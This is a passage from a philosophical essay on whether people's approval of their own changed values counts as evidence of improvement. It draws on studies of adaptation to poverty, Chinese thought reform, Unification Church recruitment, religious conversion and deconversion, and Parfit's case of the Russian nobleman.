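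The surveys that followed people who became disabled found lasting drops in average life satisfaction. These findings are some evidence against the testimony Barnes cites, but they do not refute it, because an average can fall while many individuals are glad of their lives, and poverty or poor access might account for some of the fall.

### Whether deprived people do adapt

Much of the debate assumes that people adjust their wants to bad circumstances, and people do seem to make small adjustments readily. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) surveyed 288 Americans before the presidential election between Bush and Gore and varied how likely each candidate seemed to win. Supporters of both parties rated a candidate as more desirable when his victory seemed more likely, while people without a party did not. So those who cared most about the outcome began adjusting to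 it before it happened. However, the study only tested how people adjust to an election result, which is very different from a lifetime of hunger.

The evidence on poverty itself is much less favourable to the premise. David Clark, reviewing it for development studies, concluded that people do not always adapt. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, by the economists Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi (2015), followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People were less satisfied with their lives when they were poor, and their satisfaction was lower the poorer they were. Those who stayed poor for years showed little sign of recovering their former satisfaction.

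This is strong evidence against the idea that people simply get used to poverty, but it leaves two gaps. Most of these people had known something better, and they were poor in a rich country, among people who were not. The women Nussbaum describes in Andhra Pradesh had no such comparison. The panel also measured satisfaction, whereas Elster's claim is about wants. A poor man could be dissatisfied for ten years and still stop wanting the career he once hoped for.

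Experiments in poorer countries help with the first gap. In 2022, Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and Anders Bach-Mortensen combined 45 studies of cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries, covering about 117,000 people. About two years after the transfers began, recipients had slightly better well-being and mental health, on average, than non-recipients (d = 0.10). If poor people had fully adapted to having little money, more of it should have made no lasting difference.

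People may also adapt to improvements. Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga reported in 2018 on an experiment in which a charity gave simple new houses to slum families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. The families became much more satisfied with their lives, but about eight months later, about 60% of the gain had disappeared. They presumably still preferred a sound roof to a leaking one, so the house was worth more to them than their fading satisfaction indicated.

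Eric Galbraith and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,966 people in 19 Indigenous and local communities around the world, most of which had very little money. The average rating of life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, close to the level in many rich countries. The respondents might have adapted to hardship, or they might have had enough food, land and company despite having little cash, and so had no hardship to adapt to. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, without separate measurements of how they live.

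Together, these studies give little support for presuming, as a general rule, that poor people's approval is adaptive. Anyone who suspects adaptation in a particular case needs evidence from that case.

### A worked case

Suppose that at sixteen, Leela wanted to become a nurse. The nearest training college was a day's journey away, and her parents would not let her board there. She married instead. At thirty-five, she says that a woman's proper work is in her home and that she is glad she never trained.

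We should first find out when she changed her mind. If she began to doubt nursing while she still expected to go, her parents' refusal can't explain her doubts. If she lost interest within weeks of the refusal, adaptation is more likely. She also sounds more settled if she describes the satisfactions of her own day in detail than if she mainly insists that nursing is filthy work, especially if she has never met a nurse.

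An interviewer should talk to her alone, because she may not say what she wants in front of her family. If she tells her sister that she would have loved the job but that saying so at home would start a quarrel, she has not adapted her preference and is only hiding it to avoid the quarrel.

Other women's choices are useful evidence too. If women with a similar upbringing who live close to the college often decide against training, and give the same reasons as Leela, then people form her preference even when they could train. If nearly all of those women train, her contentment looks more like a result of living far from the college.

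The best evidence would come from restoring the option. Suppose a college opens a short bus ride away and offers her a place, with a stipend and childcare, and her husband has no objection. Suppose also, for illustration, that 85% of women with a settled preference for home would turn the place down, as would 40% of those who had adapted to having no alternative, because they feel too old or have lost confidence. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, a refusal would raise the chance that her preference is settled from 50% to 68%, and an acceptance would lower it to 20%. A refusal would be much weaker evidence if she expected her family to stop her from going, because she would then refuse under either explanation.

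Even if Leela's preference is settled, it need not be an improvement on the ambition she had at sixteen. She might turn the place down because she has built a life with her daughter that she wouldn't now leave.

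## Judging approval produced by pressure or indoctrination

Leela's parents limited her choices, but nobody set out to change what she wanted. Some institutions do set out to change people's values, and also teach them to be grateful for the change. If the same process instilled both a value and approval of it, people would probably approve whether the value was good or bad. Researchers have studied this most closely in Chinese prisons of the 1950s and in new religious movements of the 1970s.

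### Thought reform in Chinese prisons

After 1949 the Chinese Communist Party ran a programme of "thought reform" in schools, offices and prisons. People had to confess past wrongs and learn to judge themselves by Communist standards. The American journalist Edward Hunter called this "brainwashing", a translation of a Chinese colloquialism, and the word soon came to suggest an irresistible method of controlling minds.

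In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, the American psychiatrist Lifton (1961) describes interviews he held in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had gone through the programme. Thirteen of the Westerners were missionaries, and many of the group had left prison only days before.

In *Brainwashing*, the social psychologist Edgar Schein divides the prison treatment into two phases, "unfreezing" and "changing". In the first, poor food, lack of sleep, chains and prolonged interrogation wore the prisoner down, and he received no letters. He shared a cell with Chinese inmates further along in their own reform. They reviled and sometimes beat him for refusing to confess, believing they were helping him, though at first he could not guess what he was supposed to confess.

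In the second phase, he began to see that his cellmates sincerely wanted to reform, and he started to judge his past as they did. He came to regard an innocent letter about a trip through farmland as economic information for the American enemy. Once he confessed in these terms, the others befriended him, ending his isolation. He had learned the new standard from the people who could stop his suffering, so he had strong reasons to be grateful to them whether or not the standard was right.

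Some prisoners praised their captors after they were freed. Schein's book with Inge Schneier and Curtis Barker, *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), quotes one who said, "We had no pressure put on us." The book draws on interviews with 15 Americans three to five years after their release. The researchers looked for people who had experienced the method at full intensity and had either changed or successfully resisted, so their sample can't show how often it worked.

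Three or four years after the releases, Lifton had news of 21 of the 25 Westerners. Most were more hostile to Communism than before prison. He counted only one lasting convert, a French Jesuit he calls Father Simon, whom he first met during the follow-up visits. Schein also found lasting conversion rare, though a few former prisoners still believed in their guilt and were grateful for the chance to reform. He estimated that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full method.

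Father Simon called his imprisonment "one of the best periods of my life". He said that his captors had kept him awake for only one night, but a European who had shared his cell remembered three days of interrogation without sleep, during which the inspector spat in Simon's face ten times. Simon told Lifton that people who think the Communists' opinions are false will call the whole thing brainwashing, and people who think they are true will say that it helped. He judged his treatment by the opinions it had given him, so self-ratification here extends to the process itself.

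Simon's approval is still better evidence than praise from someone inside the prison, because he lived among priests who disagreed with him and gained nothing by defending the Chinese government. Such loyalty is rare, but it would be strong evidence only if people improved by thought reform were much more likely to stay loyal than others who went through it. Lifton attributes Simon's loyalty to his character. Simon had thrown himself in turn into Catholicism, American science and Chinese life, so he might have stayed loyal to almost any cause that won him over.

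The other prisoners' rejection of Communism isn't neutral evidence either. They went home to countries that regarded Communism as an enemy, and Lifton's colleagues wondered whether they would undergo a second "brainwashing" there. One bishop came to describe himself as a hero who had outwitted his captors and conceded nothing, which Lifton knew to be untrue. Many of those who rejected the doctrine also felt the ordeal had made them more confident and more sensitive to other people. They could be grateful for what they had learned without endorsing Communism.

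Lifton's Chinese interviewees can't show how well thought reform worked in China. Most were refugees, and many had left partly because they disliked thought reform. Schein thought that its idealism had strongly affected many young people who stayed. But when Mao invited criticism in his "Hundred Flowers" speech, so much followed that Schein suspected much of the earlier agreement had been shallow.

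### Prisoners of the Korean War

The Chinese army used a milder version of thought reform on captured United Nations soldiers in Korea. More than 40% of the prisoners died in the first six months, mostly from hunger, cold and untreated illness. In the permanent camps, the Chinese separated officers from their men, recruited informers and withheld letters. They made prisoners attend political lectures and rewarded cooperation with better food, cigarettes and more freedom of movement.

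Many prisoners signed peace petitions or made broadcasts. Estimates of how many Americans collaborated range from 10% to 70%, depending on how researchers define collaboration. Yet Schein found virtually no ideological conversion. Most collaborators were trying to survive and often didn't foresee how the Chinese would use what they said. An internal CIA memo similarly reports little scientific evidence for brainwashing, but plenty of evidence that captors can force almost anyone to make a false statement, provided the person doesn't have to keep up the lie for long.

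Twenty-one American prisoners refused to go home after the Korean War. According to the Korean War Educator, 4,418 returned, so those who refused made up about 0.5% of the survivors. Picturing Black History's *Black Soldiers After the Korean War* reports that all but two of the 21 had come back by the 1960s. Even their refusal didn't prove that they had become Communists, since some had informed on fellow prisoners and feared punishment, and Clarence Adams, a black soldier, later said that he had wanted to escape racism at home.

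Far more prisoners refused repatriation on the other side, including 14,220 Chinese and 7,574 North Koreans according to *The Hijacked War*. Western governments presented this as a free choice against Communism, but anti-Communist prisoners controlled many of the compounds and used violence against men who wanted to go home. A listener should therefore discount what people say under such control, whichever side it favours.

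### The Unification Church workshops

Religious groups in Britain and the United States did not usually imprison their members, but many parents believed that these groups, too, could take over a person's mind. The Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, caused particular alarm. Its recruits were often well-educated young people who gave up promising careers to sell flowers in the street and married strangers Moon had chosen for them.

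The sociologist Eileen Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, recalls testing the brainwashing explanation. With independent funding and a full list of the British membership, she interviewed randomly selected members, usually for eight hours or more, and lived in the movement's centres. She also used questionnaires, and British Religion in Numbers lists replies from 224 British members, 217 workshop guests and 1,621 people who had applied to attend a workshop.

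Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years. According to a review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984), 4% of the guests were full-time members two years later. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found a similar pattern among 104 potential recruits in the United States.

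These figures are strong evidence that the recruiters had no irresistible technique, but weaker evidence against the claim that flattery, constant company and selective information won over some people who would otherwise have refused. Guests at the workshops were hardly ever alone, and their hosts complimented them constantly. One told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. Critics of the movement add that 4% is a high proportion to join after a short workshop when joining means giving up one's job and home. They also say that its recruiters in California were more deceptive than those in London. To measure the effect of the workshops, researchers would have to know how many similar people would have joined after a frank invitation and a month to think it over.

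The Encyclopedia.com entry *Brainwashing* describes the word itself as a way of exerting social control over unpopular movements. In an earlier review, *Religious Movements*, Barker (1986) notes that defenders of the concept were mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, while most sociologists rejected it. The defenders had rarely studied current members and relied mainly on people who had left.

But current members are a selected group too. Suppose 100 people join a movement after a workshop and 40 are still members two years later. A visitor to the movement's centre might find that all 40 approve of having joined, but would not meet the 60 who left. All current members can therefore approve of joining even if most of the people who joined have changed their minds.

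### What former members say, and how they left

One way to check members' approval of a religious movement is to ask people who have left, but their answers depend on how they left. From the early 1970s, some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced their faith. Barker's 1986 review reports that studies had repeatedly found that former members who left on their own condemned their old movements much less than those who had been through deprogramming.

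Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left three controversial groups, including the Unification Church. In a 1984 article, he reported that about two-thirds felt wiser for the experience, while only 9% said that the group had duped or brainwashed them. Trudy Solomon surveyed about 100 former members of the Unification Church and found that those who had more contact with its organised opponents were more likely to attribute their membership to brainwashing. In 1987, James Lewis and David Bromley compared 154 former members of various groups. Those who had been forcibly deprogrammed reported the most psychological trouble afterwards, those who had voluntarily accepted counselling about leaving reported less, and those who had received no such counselling reported the least.

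Deprogramming probably did teach people to condemn their past in many cases, since the deprogrammer supplied an account of what had happened and often would not release the person until they accepted it. But members were not randomly assigned to one way of leaving or the other. Parents may have hired deprogrammers for the children who had fared worst, or who belonged to the most controlling groups, so some of the difference between the accounts could reflect real differences in what people had been through.

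The comparison also leaves out failed deprogrammings. Barker reports that people often returned to their movement after a deprogramming, more fanatical than before and less willing to trust their parents. Surveys of former members don't include people who returned. The deprogrammed people in these surveys mostly accepted the deprogrammer's account, so we would expect them to repeat it.

The share of former members who were deprogrammed can greatly change the result of a survey. Suppose 80% of deprogrammed former members say the group brainwashed them, compared with 30% of those who left by themselves. If 70% of the sample were deprogrammed, 65% of the whole sample will report brainwashing. If only 10% were, the figure falls to 35%, even though the rate for each kind of former member is the same.

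Former members may also face pressure long after they leave. Barker attended a meeting of FAIR, a British organisation of worried relatives and other critics of new religions, at which four former members spoke. The audience pressed them to explain how their movements had manipulated them. They replied that the ideas and the members' enthusiasm had attracted them, and that they had later become disillusioned or wanted to move on. A woman shouted that the audience didn't want to hear this, and others agreed. A former member who depended on those people for support might soon learn to say that the movement had manipulated them.

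The milder accounts of people who leave by themselves aren't automatically the true ones. These people may prefer to believe that they joined and left freely, and some still have friends inside. It is safer to rely on details that people in both groups report, such as how many hours they worked, whether they could telephone home and what happened to members who voiced doubts.

### Whether an instilled value can be one's own

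Philosophers have tried to say when a desire or value really belongs to the person who has it. Their question is about autonomy, or self-government, and a value can be someone's own and still be bad. But a good test of ownership might help us set aside approval that somebody else has instilled.

Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known test of whether a desire is a person's own in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their desires. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, while a willing addict is glad to act on it. In Frankfurt's view, the willing addict has made the desire his own by identifying with it.

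Father Simon passes this test easily on most points. He believed what he had learned in prison and wanted to go on believing it. Thought reform aims to produce this attitude, so the test can't detect successful thought reform. Frankfurt accepted this sort of consequence. He wrote in 2002 that if manipulators gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for acting on it, because circumstances beyond our control shape everyone. He may be right about responsibility, but someone can be responsible for acting on a value even if their approval of it is no evidence that the value is good.

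In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman looks at how a desire arose. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. They must also be able to reflect on that development rationally, without self-deception or influences that block reflection. In later work, Christman asks whether a person would feel alienated from a trait if they considered its history.

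Simon might fail this test because he seems to have forgotten how badly the interrogators treated him. But suppose another prisoner remembers every blow and is still grateful. He has come to believe that his old self was a criminal and that only harsh treatment could cure him, so knowing the history only confirms his approval. Christman can reply that indoctrination has blocked his reflection. Showing this requires evidence other than his approval. For example, the prisoner might be unable to state an objection fairly, or might treat every doubt as proof that he needs more reform.

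Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes a case that puts more weight on how a person acquired her values. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who formed her own values over many years. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things as well and works less. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he hires experts who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, reflects on her new priorities and fully endorses them.

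Beth now has the same attitudes as Ann, so an account that considers only a person's present attitudes must treat the two alike. Mele thinks they should be treated differently, because the experts bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her values, and she can't simply shed the new ones. The result of Christman's test depends on whether we ask Beth before or after the procedure. Beforehand she would have fought it, but afterward she may be delighted that it has made her so productive.

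Mele's account works well for Beth but less well for thought reform, which did not bypass its victims' minds in the same way. Simon argued, examined his conscience and listed ten things he must never reveal, but within six months he had revealed them all. His captors used his reasoning and his sense of guilt while controlling what he heard and the consequences of his answers. *Coercive Persuasion* says that captors forced such prisoners to let themselves be persuaded. Anyone who counts every use of a person's own reasoning as a sign of autonomy would have to accept much of the result as autonomous.

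### Upbringing

Frankfurt's remark about circumstances suggests an objection to distrusting approval because it was instilled. All parents instil values in their children without the children's consent. Simon grew up in a devout family, wanted to be a priest from the age of eleven, and had two sisters who trained as nuns. He told Lifton that the Church demanded the same total acceptance as the Communists did. If his time in prison discredits his approval of Communism, his childhood seems to discredit his approval of Catholicism too.

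Defenders of a historical test reply that a small child has few settled values to override, and that good parents help a child become able to judge for itself. The dean overrode values that Beth already had. This difference is a good reason to think that he wronged her and that ordinary parents do not wrong their children. It is a weaker reason to think that approval of one's upbringing is good evidence that the upbringing improved one's values, because a child raised with cruel values may grow up as pleased with them as a child raised with kind ones.

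A more useful question is whether the same process would have produced approval of the opposite values. The dean could have had Beth made to despise philosophy, and she would have woken up equally satisfied. Her approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, whether or not her values are her own. Many upbringings come close to this, and approval of them should be discounted similarly. Others give children real opportunities to disagree. Barker found in later research that a large majority of the first generation born into the Unification Church had left it, so growing up in the movement didn't guarantee approval.

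Suppose a closed community punishes doubt, and 90% of its young adults would approve of its values if those values were good and 88% if they were bad. One young adult's approval would raise the chance that the values are good from 50% to just under 51%. Now suppose the community sends its young people to live elsewhere for two years, with their own money and no penalty for staying away. If 70% would return if the values were good and 40% if they were bad, one person's decision to return would raise the chance from 50% to about 64%. That figure would be lower if the young people knew their parents would never speak to them again unless they came back.

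## Comparing people who changed in opposite directions

Nobody can run a real person's change of values in reverse, as Beth's dean could have done with hers, but other people have often made the opposite change. In religion, for example, some people raised without a religion come to believe in one, and many people raised in one lose their faith, which researchers call deconversion.

Likelihood ratios depend on how often people approve of a change for the worse, and we usually can't identify such changes without already knowing which values are better. Comparing people who changed in opposite directions helps with this. If faith is better than unbelief, the people who lost it changed for the worse, and if unbelief is better, the converts did. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of each group approve of their change. The likelihood ratio is then 1, whichever group changed for the worse. If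 95% of converts but only 80% of former believers approved, the ratio would be about 1.19 if faith is better and 0.84 if unbelief is better. Approval would be weak evidence in both cases, and we wouldn't know whether it was evidence for or against improvement.

### Mill's competent judges

Mill's competent judges, people who have experienced both pleasures being compared, might settle some disputes of this sort. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill counts one pleasure as higher in quality than another if all or almost all of these judges decidedly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. If the judges disagree, the majority decides.

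The test works well when nearly everyone moves the same way. Hardly anyone who has learned to read would choose to be illiterate again, and people who can't read haven't experienced both. But a convert and a former believer have both lived with and without faith, and they disagree about which is better. Mill's condition about moral obligation would also exclude many of them, since converts often believe they have a duty to worship, and some people leave a church because they think honesty requires it.

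Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed the higher pleasures later give them up for lower ones. He replied that they had usually lost the capacity for the higher pleasures first, through neglect or hard circumstances. A believer could likewise say that a former believer had lost faith through lack of prayer, and an unbeliever could say that a convert had lost the habit of doubting. Each would be dismissing the other side's witness by assuming which state is higher.

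### What a majority vote would show

Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, a Pew Research Center study, that 35% of US adults no longer have the religious identity they grew up with. About 20% of all adults were raised in a religion and now have none, while 3% made the reverse change. If everyone in these two groups preferred where they ended up, Mill's majority would favour leaving by nearly seven to one.

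But far more Americans started out with a religion (86%) than without one (13%), so many more of them could leave one than join one. The proportions who crossed over are much closer, and they differ greatly by age:

| Age | Raised in a religion, now has none | Raised with none, now has a religion |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | about 23% | 26% |
| 65 and over | 13% | 46% |
| Under 30 | 35% | 20% |

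Having had more time to change would by itself raise both figures for older people, but they are less likely than the young to have left religion. Which way people move seems to depend heavily on when they grew up. A vote among older Americans, adjusted for where they started, would favour religion, while a vote among the young would favour unbelief.

The ratio of people leaving a religion to people joining it also depends on the country. Miner and Leppert (2026) present Pew's comparison of 24 countries in *Catholicism has lost people to religious switching in many countries*. In the United States, about 1.8 people leave Protestantism for each person who joins it, and 8.4 leave Catholicism for each convert, according to Deseret News (2026). In Brazil, people who have joined Protestantism outnumber those who have left it, by 15% to 6%. The Catholic magazine America (2026) reports that former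 Protestants tend to end up with no religion, while former Catholics may become Protestants or give up religion altogether. Pew's Alan Cooperman explains in Religion Unplugged's *Global Study Finds Catholicism Facing Big Losses From ‘Religious Switching’* that the figures measure changes over a whole lifetime, so they combine decisions people made decades apart.

Many of these people are not very good judges by Mill's standard. Of the Americans who left a religion for none, 53% say they left before they were 18. Someone who stopped going to church at fourteen knows what it is like to be taken to church, but may never have turned to prayer as an adult after a death in the family. Only about three in ten of those who joined a religion, or moved from one to another, did so before 18. But Pew counts people as raised without religion if they were brought up as "nothing in particular", and a child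 whose parents never mentioned God may not have thought through the case for atheism.

### Their reasons and their satisfaction

When Pew asked Americans who had left religion altogether why they left, 51% said an extremely or very important reason was that they had stopped believing the teachings, 44% said the religion hadn't been important in their lives, and 42% said they had gradually drifted away. Pew also asked people who had grown up without a religion why they now had one. Their most common answers were that they believed its teachings (61%), that it met their spiritual needs (60%) and that it gave their life meaning (55%).

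Most of these answers do little to help someone decide between the two groups. One person says the teachings turned out to be true and another says they turned out to be false, which restates the original disagreement. "I gradually drifted away" is hardly a reason, though it may accurately describe what happened.

People's reasons for changing are also different from their satisfaction with the change. *Faith & well-being*, an unsigned analysis of the American General Social Survey from 1972 to 2022, gives average happiness scores on a scale from 1 to 3: 2.12 for converts, 2.07 for people who had left religion, and 2.05 for lifelong unbelievers. A person can be happy and still regret the change, so these scores are only a rough substitute for a direct question about approval, but they suggest that converts are not much happier than people who left religion.

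### How converts and former believers retell their past

Converts and former believers know one side of the comparison only from memory. For a year and a half, the sociologist David Snow took part in Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement. Many members told him they had been wrong about their earlier feelings. One couple said they had thought they were happily married, but now saw that illusions had kept them apart. A young man who used to believe he could be happy without possessions said he had been blind to how miserable he was.

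In *The Convert as a Social Type*, Snow and Machalek (1983) call this biographical reconstruction. It typically follows the formula "then I thought ... now I know", which they take from the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann. They conclude that nobody should rely on converts alone for an account of life before conversion, though they don't accuse converts of lying. The young man may have discovered a misery he had hidden from himself, or he may be describing his past as worse than it was.

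Religious groups also teach their members how such a story should go. James Beckford showed this in a 1978 study of Jehovah's Witnesses, described in McKinnon's *The sociology of conversion narratives*. The Witnesses gave the leading part in their stories to the Watchtower Society, which directs the movement, and said they had recognised the truth gradually, not in a sudden flash. Both features match the movement's teaching. Warburg, in *Theorising conversion*, calls Beckford's conclusion a much needed warning against trusting converts' accounts uncritically. Some groups prefer a story in which nothing really changed. The neo-pagans Erin Johnston studied said they had always been this way, though most had been active in other religions.

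Former believers retell their past too. McKinnon argues that their stories are no more or less true than those of people who stay, because both groups choose to include the events that led to where they are now. In Pew's survey, 72% of people who were raised Protestant and remain Protestant remembered their childhood experience of religion as mostly positive, compared with 29% of those who now have no religion. Alper and colleagues point out that bad experiences may drive people away, or that people who leave may look back more harshly.

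Questionnaires that people filled in years earlier can help separate these explanations. Chen and Streib (2026), in *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, studied 4,451 people in Germany and the United States and measured 502 of them more than once. People who reported that they had left their childhood religion had given lower ratings to the truth of religious texts and to how religious they were, on average about eight years before that report. So a former believer who claims years of doubt may well be remembering correctly. But some may already have left when they filled in the earlier questionnaire.

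We shouldn't discount everyone's account equally to allow for how people retell their past. Bögre reports in *Conversion, Personal Identity, Life History* that the drastic pattern Snow and Machalek describe appears mainly among Hare Krishna monks and much less among people with looser ties to the movement. Someone who attends a service once a week probably has less need to reinterpret their past than someone who lives in a monastery.

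### Counting the people who changed back

Suppose 1,000 people convert to a religion and 400 of them later leave it. Of the 600 who stay, 95% approve of having converted. But those 570 people are only 57% of everyone who converted.

The other 43% did not all regret it. Some of the 400 who left may be glad of what they learned, as many former members of controversial groups are. If a quarter of them were glad, 67% of all the converts would approve, and if all of them were, 97% would. Finding the actual figure would require asking the people who left.

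The same applies to people who lose their faith. Suppose 1,000 do, 100 later return to it, and 95% of the remaining 900 approve of having left.

| | People who converted | People who lost their faith |
|---|---|---|
| Made the change | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later changed back | 400 | 100 |
| Kept the change and approve of it | 570 | 855 |
| Approval among those who kept it | 95% | 95% |
| Known approvers among all who changed | 57% | 85.5% |

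Someone who surveyed only the people who kept their change would think the two groups were identical.

Pew's figures can't fill in the second row, because they compare the religion people grew up in with the one they have now. A woman who was raised Catholic, left at twenty and came back at forty counts as someone who never switched. To find such people, researchers have to ask about every change or follow the same people for years.

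The psychologist of religion Heinz Streib has done the latter. In *Deconversion* (2012), he says that a growing number of people convert more than once, and that each new conversion involves leaving something behind. His first large study surveyed about 1,200 people in Germany and the United States. According to Bielefeld University's *Aktuelles aus Theologie und Religionsforschung*, he and his colleagues interviewed 45 of them again more than ten years later. The research has now run for about twenty years and completed a fourth round of interviews. The John Templeton Foundation's *Faith journeys are fluid* describes participants who lost their faith, converted, and lost their faith again.

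Forty-five people are too few to estimate how often this happens in the population, but cases like these show why one interview can mislead. A man who lost his faith at twenty-five, regained it at forty and lost it again at fifty-five might have approved of his latest change whenever he was asked.

### What could favour one side

If converts change back much more often than former believers do, that is some evidence against conversion. Suppose that 85% of people keep a change for the better, 65% keep a change for the worse, and the two kinds of change are equally common. Learning that a person kept a change would then raise the chance that it was an improvement from 50% to only about 57%, while learning that they reversed it would lower the chance to 30%.

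These figures are comparable only if going back is equally easy for both groups, which is often untrue. A convert who gives up may be welcomed back by relieved parents, while a former believer who has publicly denounced a church would be embarrassed to return. High-pressure groups may punish anyone who leaves. People may also lapse from a religion because it is demanding, without deciding that it was bad for them, much as people stop going to the gym without concluding that exercise is unhealthy.

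Reasons that the other side also accepts are better evidence that a change was an improvement. If a convert says that joining a church helped her stop drinking, an unbeliever can agree that this was good for her. And 32% of the Americans who left their childhood religion cited scandals involving clergy or other religious leaders, which most believers would condemn too. But such reasons usually support only part of the change, since neither the convert's sobriety nor the scandals show whether a church's doctrines are true.

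Health is another standard that both sides share. Jokela and Laakasuo (2023), in *Health trajectories of individuals who quit active religious attendance*, used four American studies to follow 6,592 people who had attended services at least monthly and then stopped. Over ten years, their depressive symptoms, well-being, smoking and heavy drinking did not begin to worsen after they stopped. This is good evidence against a believer's claim that leaving generally ruins people's lives. It is weaker evidence about losing faith itself, because people can stop attending and still believe.

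New information can decisively favour one side, because a religious change usually involves beliefs about facts as well as values. The philosopher Antony Flew argued in *The Presumption of Atheism* that the burden of proof lies with believers. In 2004 he announced that he now believed in a god, partly because of the complexity of living things. Other people can examine that argument, and Flew's satisfaction with his new view does not strengthen it.

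A fair test would give each group the information that had persuaded the other. Suppose 100 converts read the arguments and evidence that had persuaded former believers, and 100 former believers read what had persuaded the converts. If 20 converts changed their minds and only two former believers did, that would count against the converts' view, unless the material the converts read was better written. If hardly anyone in either group changed their mind, the groups probably didn't disagree because they had different information.

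### Why both sides object to the comparison

Many believers would deny that gaining and losing faith are comparable. Snow heard a newcomer say that the Buddhist movement's recruiting was just like Christians witnessing in the street. A convert of several years objected that the Buddhists' recruiting was an act of mercy, while proselytising meant pressuring people. Snow and Machalek think converts resist such comparisons because they hold their faith to be unique and sacred. That may explain the objection, but it doesn't show it to be wrong.

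One can build a more careful version from Alvin Plantinga's *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000). Plantinga argues that if Christianity is true, God has probably given people a natural capacity to know him, which sin has damaged and faith helps to repair. In that case, a former believer who says they lost nothing is like someone who has gone deaf and says that people overvalue music. We would have no reason to give that judgment as much weight as a convert's.

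Plantinga recognises that the argument depends on Christianity being true, and members of other religions can argue in the same way. About 10% of American adults have moved from one religion to another. When Pew asked them why they had left the first, 48% rated a sense of being called to a different faith as very or extremely important. If one person feels called out of the Catholic Church and another feels called into it, at least one of them has probably misunderstood the call.

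Unbelievers may instead object that most people take their religion from their parents, so a person who gives it up has had to question what they were taught, whereas a convert may simply have wanted comfort. The study by Chen and Streib offers some support for this. People who left their religion were more open to new experience beforehand, and afterwards they scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard.

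But someone raised by atheists also has to question their upbringing to convert. Many of the Americans who left describe drifting away, which takes little independence of mind, especially for a young person whose friends have left too. And people who enjoy thinking hard can still reach the wrong answer.

Someone with good independent reasons to believe in God, or not to, may reasonably accept one of these objections and discount the testimony of people who changed in the opposite direction. But then those reasons settle the question, and the approval of people who changed in the favoured direction adds very little.

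### When both changes may be improvements

The comparison assumes that at most one of the two changes was an improvement. This is right if the question is whether God exists or whether a church's moral teaching is correct, but it may be wrong if the question is which life is better for a particular person. One person can benefit from moving to the country, and another from moving to the city.

People who lose their faith seem to differ from other believers before they leave. In Chen and Streib's study, they were already less religious, more open to experience and less extraverted, and they reported poorer relations with other people. Congregational life may have suited them badly from the start. A sociable person who was lonely without a religion might gain as much by joining a congregation as these people gained by leaving one.

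Someone wondering whether to convert should therefore look for people who resembled them before the change, including some who later left the religion. A shy sceptic, for example, will learn little from the happiness of outgoing converts who had always half believed.

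## Consulting the earlier self and binding the later one

The best person to compare a convert with is the same person before the conversion. If that earlier self left a verdict on the change in a diary, a promise or a contract, we can compare it with the later approval. Some people also try to make the earlier verdict binding on their later selves.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind, and to regard the man who asks for it as a "corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask for her consent, and says he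 releases her from the promise.

Most of us think that someone who received a promise can waive it if they are thinking clearly, as Parfit supposes the husband is. Parfit suggests that the wife can still refuse him if she believes she made her promise to someone who no longer exists. He thinks that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, which weakens over time. After a great change of ideals, it can be natural to speak of a new self, much as historians divide England's history into periods such as Anglo-Saxon and Tudor.

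### Whether a changed person is someone else

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) points out that this reasoning also counts against the young man. Parfit accepts that a promise can bind only the person who makes it. If the middle-aged husband is a different self, the young man was giving away somebody else's inheritance. The wife has probably changed over twenty years too, so she may no longer be bound by what she promised as a bride. And if the husband is only partly a new self, he presumably keeps some right to release her.

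Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, objects to treating the phases of a life as separate people. She argues that we have practical reasons to regard ourselves as one agent, whatever the metaphysics, because a body can't carry out two conflicting decisions at once, and careers and friendships take years. Even the Russian can hardly intend to give away land he doesn't yet own without identifying with the man who will inherit it.

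Korsgaard adds that people can change drastically and remain themselves if the change results from their own actions, or from reactions for which they are responsible. On this view, a husband who studied farming and concluded that dividing the estates would ruin the peasants would still be the same man, and could release his wife. He might not be the same man if a surgeon had secretly altered his brain. The case of a man who has slowly grown used to luxury is less clear. Korsgaard recognises that it can be hard to separate changing oneself from being changed, and doesn't try to settle such cases.

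### What people owe to aims they have given up

Parfit gives the earlier self little authority in ordinary cases. From age seven to twenty-four, he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, though he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile, and he finds it hard to believe that he still has a reason to write poems. If people lose a desire because they have rejected the ideal behind it, Parfit thinks they can reasonably ignore the old desire, unless they regard their change of mind as a corruption.

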